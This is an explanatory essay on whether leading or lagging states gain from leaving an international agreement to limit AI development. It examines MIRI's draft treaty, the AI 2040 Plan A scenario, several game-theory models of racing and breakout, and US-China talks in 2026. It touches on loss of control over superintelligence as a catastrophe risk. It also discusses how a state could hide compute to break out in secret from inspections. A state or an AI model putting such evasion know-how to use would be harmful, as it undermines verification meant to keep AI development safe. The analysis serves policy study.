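# Which states gain from leaving an agreement to limit AI development: leaders or laggards

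## What an AI development limit freezes, and what leaving it means

In an agreement to limit AI development, states promise not to build AI beyond a certain scale or level of ability. Most people who propose one fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes humans at every mental task, and want to delay it until someone knows how to control it. Others care more about AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or about a race between the United States and China that ends in war. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, but research groups have written a few drafts and scenarios, some of which borrow heavily from nuclear arms control.

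When a limit on AI development took effect, some parties would already have the strongest models, the most chips and the most experienced engineers, while others would have little of any of these. The limit would stop all of them from advancing further and leave the gaps between them roughly unchanged. Each party would therefore have its own reasons to stay and to leave.

### Two designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, drafted one treaty text. Its researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until the danger has passed, possibly for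 decades. The two countries would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would run the system from day to day.

The draft caps the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and the amount of calculation this takes gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. Scher and colleagues would rather cap ability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The last column of the table gives the time each run would need on 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

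| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |

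Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than those 16 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could watch it. The cap is slightly below the compute used to train the better models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many small sites.

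The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, proposed a different limit in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a fictional scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, Washington and Beijing agree to slow AI development, pause it in 2035 when systems match top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence in the scenario would have arrived in 2030. As in MIRI's draft, the governments hold back progress in algorithms, but they keep adding hardware, which drives most of the remaining progress. Plan A also calls for making the ideas behind new methods public, whereas MIRI's draft would forbid people to publish or teach banned methods.

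Both differences would affect any later exit. The parties to Plan A would start their pause with many more chips, and a trailing country would have seen much more of the leader's recipe.

### Ahead and behind

An agreement's permitted frontier is the most capable AI it lets any party build. During Plan A's pause, this is AI at the level of a top expert. In the MIRI draft, it is the most capable AI that the approved methods can produce with 10²⁴ FLOP. A leading state is a party at or near the permitted frontier, usually the one with the most compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI). A lagging state is one whose own AI is well below the frontier. Its lag is the number of months since the leading state first reached the capability that the lagging state has now.

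Scher and colleagues guessed that, in 2025, China's closest company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused, and that the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years if both countries stopped. So "lagging" covers both a close rival and countries with no serious AI developer, and these may have little in common when it comes to leaving an agreement.

### What stays unequal under a cap

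Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their cap in mid-2025. Their draft would let people keep using models that already exist when the agreement is signed, with only light further training. Read literally, this means a leading state whose companies own a model above the cap could keep using it, while a lagging state without one could not build its equal, because the training run would break the cap. Open release reduces this advantage, since anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights (the internal numbers that make it up), but it doesn't help with models that companies keep to themselves.

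States can also use old models for new work after a limit takes effect. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI was not obviously good enough at research for its use alone to bring superintelligence much closer. They add that with stronger models, inspectors would have to monitor use as well as training, and that use is much harder to verify. The later a limit comes, the more the leading state could do without any forbidden training.

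Chips also stay with their owners. The draft has governments declare and concentrate them, but large data centres can remain where they are, in private hands. By the paper's figures, 16 H100s need two years to reach the cap. At that rate, 100,000 of them, a very large site by 2025 standards, would need about three hours, and 1,000 would need about twelve days, assuming the work divides perfectly among the chips, which it does not quite do. This difference has little effect on what anyone can train while everyone obeys, but it largely determines how fast they can train once somebody stops.

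A lagging state would find it hard to close that gap from inside the agreement. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines they require. Under the draft, parties could normally trade finished chips, but they could trade chip-making equipment only if Washington and Beijing both agreed after weighing the risk that the buyer would withdraw. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no party could stockpile them for a quick breakout. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip supply chain and then leave. Their remedy makes a laggard's exit less dangerous by keeping the country behind, which gives some countries a reason to resent the treaty from the start. China would suffer less from this than most, because it has a veto and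 an emerging chip industry of its own. The terms are harsher for a third country, since even a week's run on 16 chips would reach the threshold for needing American and Chinese approval.

Staff are harder to count. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, and they cite David Luan, the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of compute. They reached their estimate by adding up the contributor lists of six models. The three American lists (GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3) total 2,164 names and the three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2) total 544. That four-to-one ratio is weak evidence of a gap in skill, because companies differ in whom they credit, and the Chinese teams came fairly close to the frontier with their shorter lists. Whatever the true ratio, these people would keep their knowledge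 even if a ban stopped them from working on frontier AI. Their advantage would presumably fade with time, more over the decades MIRI envisions than over Plan A's five years.

The MIRI draft's articles on training, chips and research put no cap on power stations or grids, though inspectors can use power consumption as a clue to hidden data centres. A party could therefore keep adding generating capacity for ordinary reasons and have it ready for data centres if the limits ended.

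### Why a cap on compute does not stop progress

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If a cap stays at *C* FLOP and this trend continues for *t* years, a training run at the cap will be as capable as a run of *C* × 3ᵗ FLOP would have been when the parties signed.

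After one year, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match what took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement was signed, which is all the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. After a little over four years, the efficiency gain would reach a hundredfold. An ability that used to require a run at the prohibited threshold would then require only 10²² FLOP, which 16 chips can perform in a week without anyone's approval.

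Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of average progress. A similar jump during an agreement could leave inspectors enforcing an outdated threshold with little warning.

This arithmetic probably overstates the leak. The threefold trend comes from years in which companies did research freely on ever larger clusters. Under a cap, they would have fewer chips for experiments and fewer people allowed to run them, though any estimate of how much the trend would slow is a guess. In an emergency, the inspectorate's head could also lower the thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both Washington and Beijing approved it.

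This is why the MIRI draft bans research as well as large training runs, and why Plan A tries to slow it. Both measures have gaps. Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers using commonly available hardware could pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. Some readers of Plan A think it does too little about this risk, because limits on giant data centres would stop mattering if somebody published a method that yields superhuman AI on modest hardware. Even if only the two governments had such a method, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

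### Leaving, openly or in secret

A state withdraws openly when it uses the agreement's exit clause and notifies the other parties. It attempts a secret breakout when it resumes forbidden development while still claiming to comply. (Scher and colleagues use "breakout" more loosely, for any attempt to create superintelligence before others can step in.) Inspections are effective against secret breakout, but they do little against open withdrawal beyond showing where the chips are, so the coalition has to rely on pressure.

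Under the MIRI draft, states outside the agreement first lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. The draft suggests that parties could also refuse to rent them computing power. Sanctions come next, followed by other means of disrupting their AI projects. A country that imports all its chips would feel the loss of supply at once and would have to make do with those it already had. The United States, home to Nvidia and many of the largest data centres, could carry on for longer, though it too would eventually need Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. A state that breaks out secretly avoids these measures until it is discovered, but it can use only the chips and people it can hide.

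### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Actual diplomacy is far from any such agreement. At the White House in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue talks on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the new dialogue would meet by November. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted afterwards by the American broadcaster VOA, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thought the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

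The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

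Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

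Most recently, on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Trump's tone has changed since September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails at all. But at the Shenzhen summit he had also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", and his remark hardly suggests a cap on development.

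Meanwhile, the competition continues. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent, defending that policy, said China was "probably many years behind" in chips and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

Suppose the two governments signed a cap anyway. Each would have to keep assessing what the other could do with the chips, people and models it still had under the cap. A leading state that leaves can immediately start work on AI that nobody has built. A lagging state must first catch up with the leader, probably with fewer chips, though it knows that the leader's AI can be built and may know a good deal about how. Is leaving more attractive to the leader or the laggard?

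## When leaving pays: a simple calculation for unequal parties

A party to an agreement can compare what it gets by staying with what it could expect from a race. Aarne and Petrie (2025) reduced this comparison to a short formula in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their report is mostly about AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to inspectors how the chips had been used, and in the appendix they ask whether two rival powers would keep an agreement that relied on such chips. They mostly treat the powers as equals, but the formula also works for a leader and a laggard.

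### The condition for staying

In the model, each power either keeps to the agreement or secretly breaks it. Once the other side notices a violation, it abandons the limits too, and both race until one wins or a catastrophe ruins them both. Aarne and Petrie set the value of a working agreement at 1 for each party and measure everything else against that. U(W) is the value of winning the race. The chance that the race ends in catastrophe is *p*, which covers loss of control over AI, a war between the racing powers and catastrophic misuse. The chance that a party wins if it is the first to break the agreement is *q*. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A party does better by staying as long as

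U(W) × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

The left side is the value of the prize, multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens and by the chance that this party wins.

Aarne and Petrie's example uses U(W) = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1. The first two terms multiply to 1.35, so a state gains from leaving only if *q* is above 1/1.35, or about 0.74. It would have to think its odds of winning were roughly three to one. If inspectors caught violations quickly, two equal powers would rarely have such odds, because both would restart at nearly the same time and *q* would stay close to one half.

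Both inputs are judgement calls. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put U(W) between 2 and 10, and a state that only wanted to keep what it has would put it near 1. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a reasonable balance. For *p* they started from a 2023 survey in which the median response from 2,778 machine learning researchers was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They chose a higher value because the researchers' answers allowed for the possibility that states would coordinate, and probably left out lesser disasters such as a great-power war.

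The threshold falls only slightly, to 0.70, if *p* is just 0.05. It is much more sensitive to the value of winning. At U(W) = 2 it drops to 0.56, and *p* would have to rise to about a third to restore it to its previous value.

If a race is dangerous enough, even certain victory is not worth it. By the formula, this happens when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third when winning is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print the cutoff as 1/U(W). This looks like a slip, since it agrees with their own inequality only when U(W) is exactly 2.)

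### Unequal chances of winning

The table keeps U(W) = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1 for every party but gives the parties different chances of winning. These chances are illustrative, not estimates, and neither they nor the results come from Aarne and Petrie.

| Party | Chance of winning if it leaves first | Value of leaving, where staying is worth 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader, far ahead | 0.9 | 1.215 |
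| Near equal | 0.6 | 0.81 |
| Far laggard | 0.1 | 0.135 |

Only the leader gains by leaving. The far laggard would give up an agreement worth 1 for a gamble worth about a seventh of that.

The leader also needs secrecy less. It would be likely to win mainly because it has more chips and better models, so it would probably still win if it announced its exit and everyone restarted on the same day. If the announcement lowered its chance from 0.9 to 0.85, leaving would still be worth about 1.15. A near equal gets most of its advantage from moving first. If it left openly, its chance would fall to about one half and leaving would be worth 0.675. To gain from leaving, it would have to leave in secret and build a large enough head start to raise its chance above 0.74. The size of that head start depends on how quickly the others notice and respond, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models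 in a fuller game.

The table also assumes that the agreement is worth as much to a laggard as to the leader, which is doubtful because a laggard would be stuck in second place or worse, with little prospect of building its own chip industry. If the agreement is worth only 0.5 to such a state and winning is still worth 1.5, its threshold for *q* falls to 0.5/1.35, or about 0.37. A far laggard with a one-in-ten chance is still well below this, and would gain by leaving only if the agreement were worth less than 0.135 to it.

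For a close rival with a 0.6 chance of winning, however, leaving is worth 0.81, well above the 0.5 that an agreement is worth. So the laggard most likely to leave is one that is close behind and unhappy with its place. China, whose best company was perhaps six months behind in 2025, fits this description much better than a country with no serious AI developer.

### What a laggard could offer the leader

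Aarne and Petrie consider unequal starting points when they discuss whether a state would join an agreement. They write that joining could still make sense for a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning, given plausible values for the prize and the danger. It does not make sense at the values in their own example, where the race would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that leader, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. The leader would join if it valued winning at less than about 1.39 or put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent. Both changes are small, so their claim is defensible, but small differences in what a government believes could decide whether it joins.

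They add that a laggard could make the agreement worth more to the leader by offering concessions. The leader with an 80 percent chance would need the agreement to be worth about 8 percent more, and the leader in the table, with a 90 percent chance, about 22 percent more.

A far laggard should be willing to give up a good deal to keep the leader in the agreement. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to each side. If the leader left first with a 90 percent chance of winning, the resulting race would be worth 0.135 to the laggard. The race would be worth 1.35 to the two sides combined, while the agreement would be worth 2. If they could transfer value freely, they could easily find a split that both preferred to racing.

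In practice it would not pass freely. A laggard can offer trade terms or a smaller share of the permitted chips, but a leader that wants military dominance may not accept these as a substitute. The leader would also have to believe that the concessions would last as long as the limits. The MIRI draft already gives the leader a similar concession by letting parties keep using models they trained above the cap.

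In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a bargain in which the laggard stays out of one kind of technology and the leader shares discoveries of other kinds in return. Whether this prevents a race depends on the size of the gap between them. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, sharing raises what the laggard gets by staying in the agreement, which would matter most for a close rival that already has a fair chance of winning.

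### If losing is not the end

Aarne and Petrie concede that it is unrealistic to assume that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, since a state would presumably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They expect that a more realistic value for losing would make leaving somewhat more tempting, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low.

Adding a term for the value of losing, L, shows who would feel this most. The value of leaving becomes

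(1 − *p*) × [*q* × U(W) + (1 − *q*) × L]

With L = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, the leader's value of leaving barely changes, from 1.215 to 1.26, because the leader rarely loses. The value for the near equal rises from 0.81 to 0.99, almost the same as staying. The value for the far laggard quadruples, from 0.135 to 0.54. The far laggard still stays if the agreement is worth 1 to it. If being frozen in its place is worth only 0.5, leaving is now slightly better, and this holds whenever L is above about 0.45.

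So whether the far laggard stays in the agreement depends on how much worse it would be to lose the race than to stay behind under the limits. Losing would be much worse if the winner could dictate terms to everyone else. But if the winner mainly grew richer and sold its AI abroad, a poor country with no hope of winning might prefer that to decades under a cap, even after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, and would then want the limits lifted.

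Aarne and Petrie also treat winning and catastrophe as all-or-nothing. They argue that any mixed outcome is worth the same as some gamble between a very good result and a terrible one, so a more detailed model would give the same kind of answer. The arithmetic is right, but the simplification leaves out the possibility that a laggard leaves for a smaller gain, by reaching the permitted frontier and stopping there.

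Suppose that catching up with the leaders is worth 1 to a laggard, that its present place is worth 0.5, and that the risk of catastrophe is still 10 percent. If failure left it with nothing, for instance because sanctions ruined its economy, leaving would be worthwhile only with about a 56 percent chance of catching up. If failure only put it back where it started, an 11 percent chance would be enough. The real risk is probably lower than 10 percent here, because others have already built AI of that kind without a catastrophe.

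Aarne and Petrie's assumption that any violation ends the agreement for everyone is also less plausible for this kind of exit, because the United States and China might well keep their own limits if a country five years behind dropped out.

### The trust dilemma

In the table, the leader is tempted to leave only if winning is worth clearly more than a safe stalemate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes that it is. Some Americans want to race because they think the first country with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts that premise but argues that it makes racing extremely dangerous. Rivals facing permanent defeat might attack the American project's data centres before it finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power would also be a mortal threat if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people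 in charge could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which a country races only if it expects its rival to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, so a country would do better by racing alone than under mutual restraint.

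Holding back can require little trust. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*, holding back is worth 10*t* and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*). Holding back is better once *t* exceeds one ninth, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think even very imperfect inspections could support an agreement.

On Katzke and Futerman's numbers, racing alone is worth a fifth as much as the agreement, while for the leader in the table it is worth 1.215 times as much. They assume that states care about survival rather than expansion, which lowers the value of winning, and they include the risks of war and a takeover at home. If winning is worth 1.5 times the agreement and the leader has a 90 percent chance of it, the probability of losing control, *p*, must be above 26 percent for the leader to stay. Katzke and Futerman take no position on that probability, so they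 don't show that it is that high. The risk of war they describe is greatest for the leader, though, because rivals have the strongest reason to attack the project closest to success, while a near equal that thinks it can win has less reason to attack.

A leader can also leave out of fear rather than ambition. In another of their examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and is 90 percent sure it can control the system. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds, accepting a 10 percent chance of disaster to avoid a 20 percent one. A leading state that suspected a laggard of a secret breakout would face the same choice, even if the agreement otherwise suited it.

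### How the gap affects the danger

The calculation so far uses the same chance of catastrophe whatever the distance between the racers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives reasons to expect that chance to shrink as the leader's lead grows. In its model, each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

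Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second-place team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. When *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 runs an 80 percent risk of disaster, and a leader ahead by 0.8 runs a 20 percent risk. When *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 brings a 60 percent risk, and any lead above 0.5 brings none.

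A bigger lead therefore makes a departing leader both more likely to win and more likely to survive winning. Armstrong and colleagues did not model an agreement, but their result fits roughly into Aarne and Petrie's formula. With full information the leader always wins, so *q* = 1 and *p* = 1 − Δ. If winning is worth 1.5, the leader gains from leaving once its lead passes two thirds, where a lead of 1 equals the capability gained by abandoning every precaution. Near equals would face almost certain disaster if they left, so both should prefer to stay.

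Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their formula leaves out this effect. A state very likely to win could give up part of its lead to make its AI safer, so they think the formula overstates how strongly a very high risk would keep every state in the agreement.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, *e* = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and about 67 percent if both know everything. The parties to an agreement would learn a good deal about one another through inspections, so if an agreement between near equals collapsed, they would start racing with a clear idea of how close the race was.

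### If the agreement only slows the race

Other models suggest that the laggard is more tempted to leave. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, models two countries choosing between a baseline and an accelerated pace of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace humans at most or all tasks of economic or military value. One of the two is certain to build it. The builder gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*, from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

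Accelerating is then the better choice, whatever the other country does, when

(0.5 − *x*) × (A − B) > *c*

For example, if A = 10, B = 4 and *x* = 0.3, a country that accelerates while its rival stays careful gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the harm from the danger is less than 1.2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

Abraham and colleagues treat the countries as identical and leave unequal payoffs to future work, but their inequality depends on how much a country's chance of winning rises when it accelerates. Aarne and Petrie's formula instead uses the whole chance of winning. A leader that would win 90 percent of the time at the baseline pace can add at most ten percentage points by accelerating, while a laggard with a 10 percent chance may be able to add more. The models differ because somebody still builds AGI in RAND's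 baseline, usually the leader, so the leader already has most of the prize without leaving.

In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Restraint then lasts if the regular losses from breaking it outweigh the occasional chance at the prize. In the example above with *c* = 0.2, accelerating has a net gain of 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds when it earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, restraint must earn at least 1 more. A far laggard that would lose its supply of chips by leaving, as in the MIRI draft, has a strong reason to stay as long as AGI seems distant.

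*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, includes the capability gap in its game. Each state either pauses or races. Racing makes a state faster but brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Even when both pause, one eventually wins, and the leader has the better odds. In one situation, called Subversion, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it.

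Their formulas show how this can happen. Take a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on their scale), in which the leader wins 90 percent of the time if both pause. Racing alone would raise the leader's chance from 90 to about 98 percent, which is not worth a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It would raise the laggard's chance from 10 to about 33 percent, so the laggard races unless it considers a catastrophe at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader would keep pausing even if the laggard raced, as long as it considers a catastrophe at least about as bad as a safe win is good.

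So the laggard in this example gains from leaving only if the leader does not respond. If the leader raced too, the laggard's chance would drop back to 10 percent, with an added 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and it would have done better to keep pausing. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also find that a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The same is true when the rivals are only moderately hostile, but not when they are highly hostile.

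Who wants to leave an agreement may depend on whether it stops the race or only postpones it. Under the MIRI draft, the halt could last for decades with no fixed end, so a leader that wanted to win would gain nothing by waiting. Plan A ends its pause in 2040, and a leader that expected to still be ahead then could get most of the benefit of winning by waiting. A laggard that expected to still be behind would have more reason to leave early.

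## What a leading state could gain beyond the permitted frontier

A leader that expects to still be ahead when a pause ends has little reason to leave early unless it would gain much more than it would by waiting. Leaving would give it AI that nobody else has, starting with its first successful training run. A laggard that left on the same day would gain no ability that its rivals lack until it had caught up.

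The leader's first advances beyond the permitted frontier could still be small. How much it gains, and how soon, depends on how fast AI improves from there. Nobody has observed this progress, so the estimates come from modeling.

### A model of the sprint

In the single-author working paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rival powers that have paused AI development and asks how quickly one could pull ahead by breaking the pause. Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of what any country can do. Several come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), where they are example numbers in proposals that the group drew up in about a week. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped to derive the algebra, write the code and edit the text, and Gan checked its output.

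The model measures capability on an index, *F*, that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate machine learning engineering. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The pause begins with the leader at 0. Progress at any moment equals

φ(F) × √(*xK*)

where *K* is a country's compute, *x* is the share of it that goes into making AI more capable, and φ(F) is how productive research is at capability *F*. Productivity rises tenfold between 0 and 1, because better AI helps with the research. The square root reflects diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. Gan has compute doubling every six months, which means that research capacity, √(*xK*), doubles every twelve.

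At full speed, with half of all compute going into capability research, the index takes 18 months to rise from 0 to 1. It takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and about 3 more to reach 1. By Gan's equations, a leader that left on the first day of the pause would reach only 0.10 after six months and 0.29 after twelve, so most of its gain would come in the last few months.

The 18-month estimate is very uncertain. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the same stretch have medians between 9 and 18 months. The fastest forecast gives a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 3.6 years, and in the slowest that figure is 15.5 years. The index also fits the two main proposals poorly. MIRI's cap would freeze AI well before the index begins, and Plan A's pause would start roughly where the index ends. A leader that left Plan A would be heading for superintelligence, which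 Gan does not model.

### What a pause does to a later sprint

The agreement in Gan's model stops research on more capable AI, but both countries keep adding chips and data centres. The longer the pause lasts, the more compute the leading state can use if it leaves. The AI Futures Project calls such idle compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could produce a very fast takeoff once an agreement ends.

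The table shows the leader's progress if it leaves at the start of the pause, after one year, or after two. The index figures follow from Gan's equations but don't appear in the paper.

| Month in which the leader leaves | Compute, relative to the start | Research speed at the same capability | Index after six months of sprinting | Months to finish the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 18.0 |
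| 12 | 4 | 2 | 0.23 | 11.2 |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 0.73 | 6.5 |

A two-year pause cuts the run to about a third of its original length. Six months after leaving, the leader would already be well into the part of the index where AI speeds up research most.

A leader gains from waiting in this way only if the stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that it will, but acknowledges that a pause could change the incentive to invest. Companies might well continue to buy chips if they could sell more services from existing models, and the AI Futures Project suggests that a simple pause could require them to use all their compute that way. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the Executive Council could limit chip production, and the leader would lose this gain if the stock of compute stopped growing.

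### How long the others would have

The response window is the time other parties have to act before a state that breaks out gains a lasting advantage. In the main version of the model, Gan assumes this window is 12 months if the leader breaks out. In a variant, it shrinks as compute grows.

For this variant, Gan has to specify how far the leader must get. Suppose the lead becomes decisive once the leader has covered as much of the index as a full-speed run covers in its first Δ months. The window is the time a breakout starting in month *d* of the pause needs to cover the same distance.

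A given stretch of the index always takes the same total amount of research, because the productivity at each level of capability is fixed. Research capacity grows in proportion to e^{γt}, where γ = ln 2/12. Adding it up over the first Δ months of a run that starts with the pause gives a total of

(e^{γΔ} − 1)/γ

A run that starts in month *d* begins with e^{γd} times as much capacity, so over τ months it does

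e^{γd}(e^{γτ} − 1)/γ

Setting the two equal and solving for τ gives the window:

τ = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^{γΔ} − 1)e^{−γd}]

If Δ is 12, then e^{γΔ} is 2 and the bracket becomes 1 + e^{−γd}. The bracket equals 2 at the start of the pause, which gives a window of 12 months. After one year it equals 1.5 and the window is 7.0 months. After two years it equals 1.25 and the window is 3.9 months. The leader does not advance during this time, and inspectors would see the same gap between the two countries as on the first day.

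The formula depends only on Δ, *d* and how fast research capacity grows, not on the 18-month run or the tenfold rise in productivity. A doubling of compute every six months, or a fourfold increase each year, may be too fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute stock at around 2.2 times a year. At that rate, with Δ still at 12, the window would be 8.6 months after one year of pause and 6.0 after two, so a two-year pause would cut it by half instead of two thirds. Epoch measures the stock in dollars, so computing power may have grown faster.

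The formula also assumes that the leader can put half of its national compute into the breakout from the first day. This is plausible for an open withdrawal, but other states would know about it and could restart too. A leader trying to avoid detection could use only the compute it could hide. With a hundredth of the compute the formula assumes, it would work at a tenth of the speed, and after a two-year pause it would need about 22 months to make the progress that would otherwise take 3.9 months.

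### What would make a lead decisive

A decisive lead is large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals before they can recover. Gan assumes this size, Δ, rather than deriving it, and the answer depends heavily on the assumption. After a two-year pause, the window is 1.7 months if six months of full-speed progress are enough for a decisive lead, and 6.5 months if the leader has to finish the whole run.

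At Δ = 12, the leader has a decisive lead at 0.29 on the index. Its AI would be clearly better than an automated engineer but still far from surpassing the best scientists in every field. A government would have to believe that such an AI was enough to dominate a rival great power.

Those who expect small leads to be decisive usually think that AI will speed up its own development. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a point beyond which the leader can keep or widen its advantage indefinitely, and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who finds it plausible that after a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Gan's model shows how this could happen. If a follower starts six months behind, has half the leader's compute and learns nothing from the leader, and both run at full speed from the start, the follower is at first 0.06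 behind on the index. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is at 0.29. It is still six months behind, but the capability gap is about twelve times as large.

A large lead in AI capability does not necessarily bring military dominance. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military power and also undermined existing deterrents. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could develop their own systems and keep up, unless one state developed its AI unimpeded, which they consider unlikely. An agreement could make unimpeded development more likely, though, because rivals that comply don't compete with the leader until they notice that it has left.

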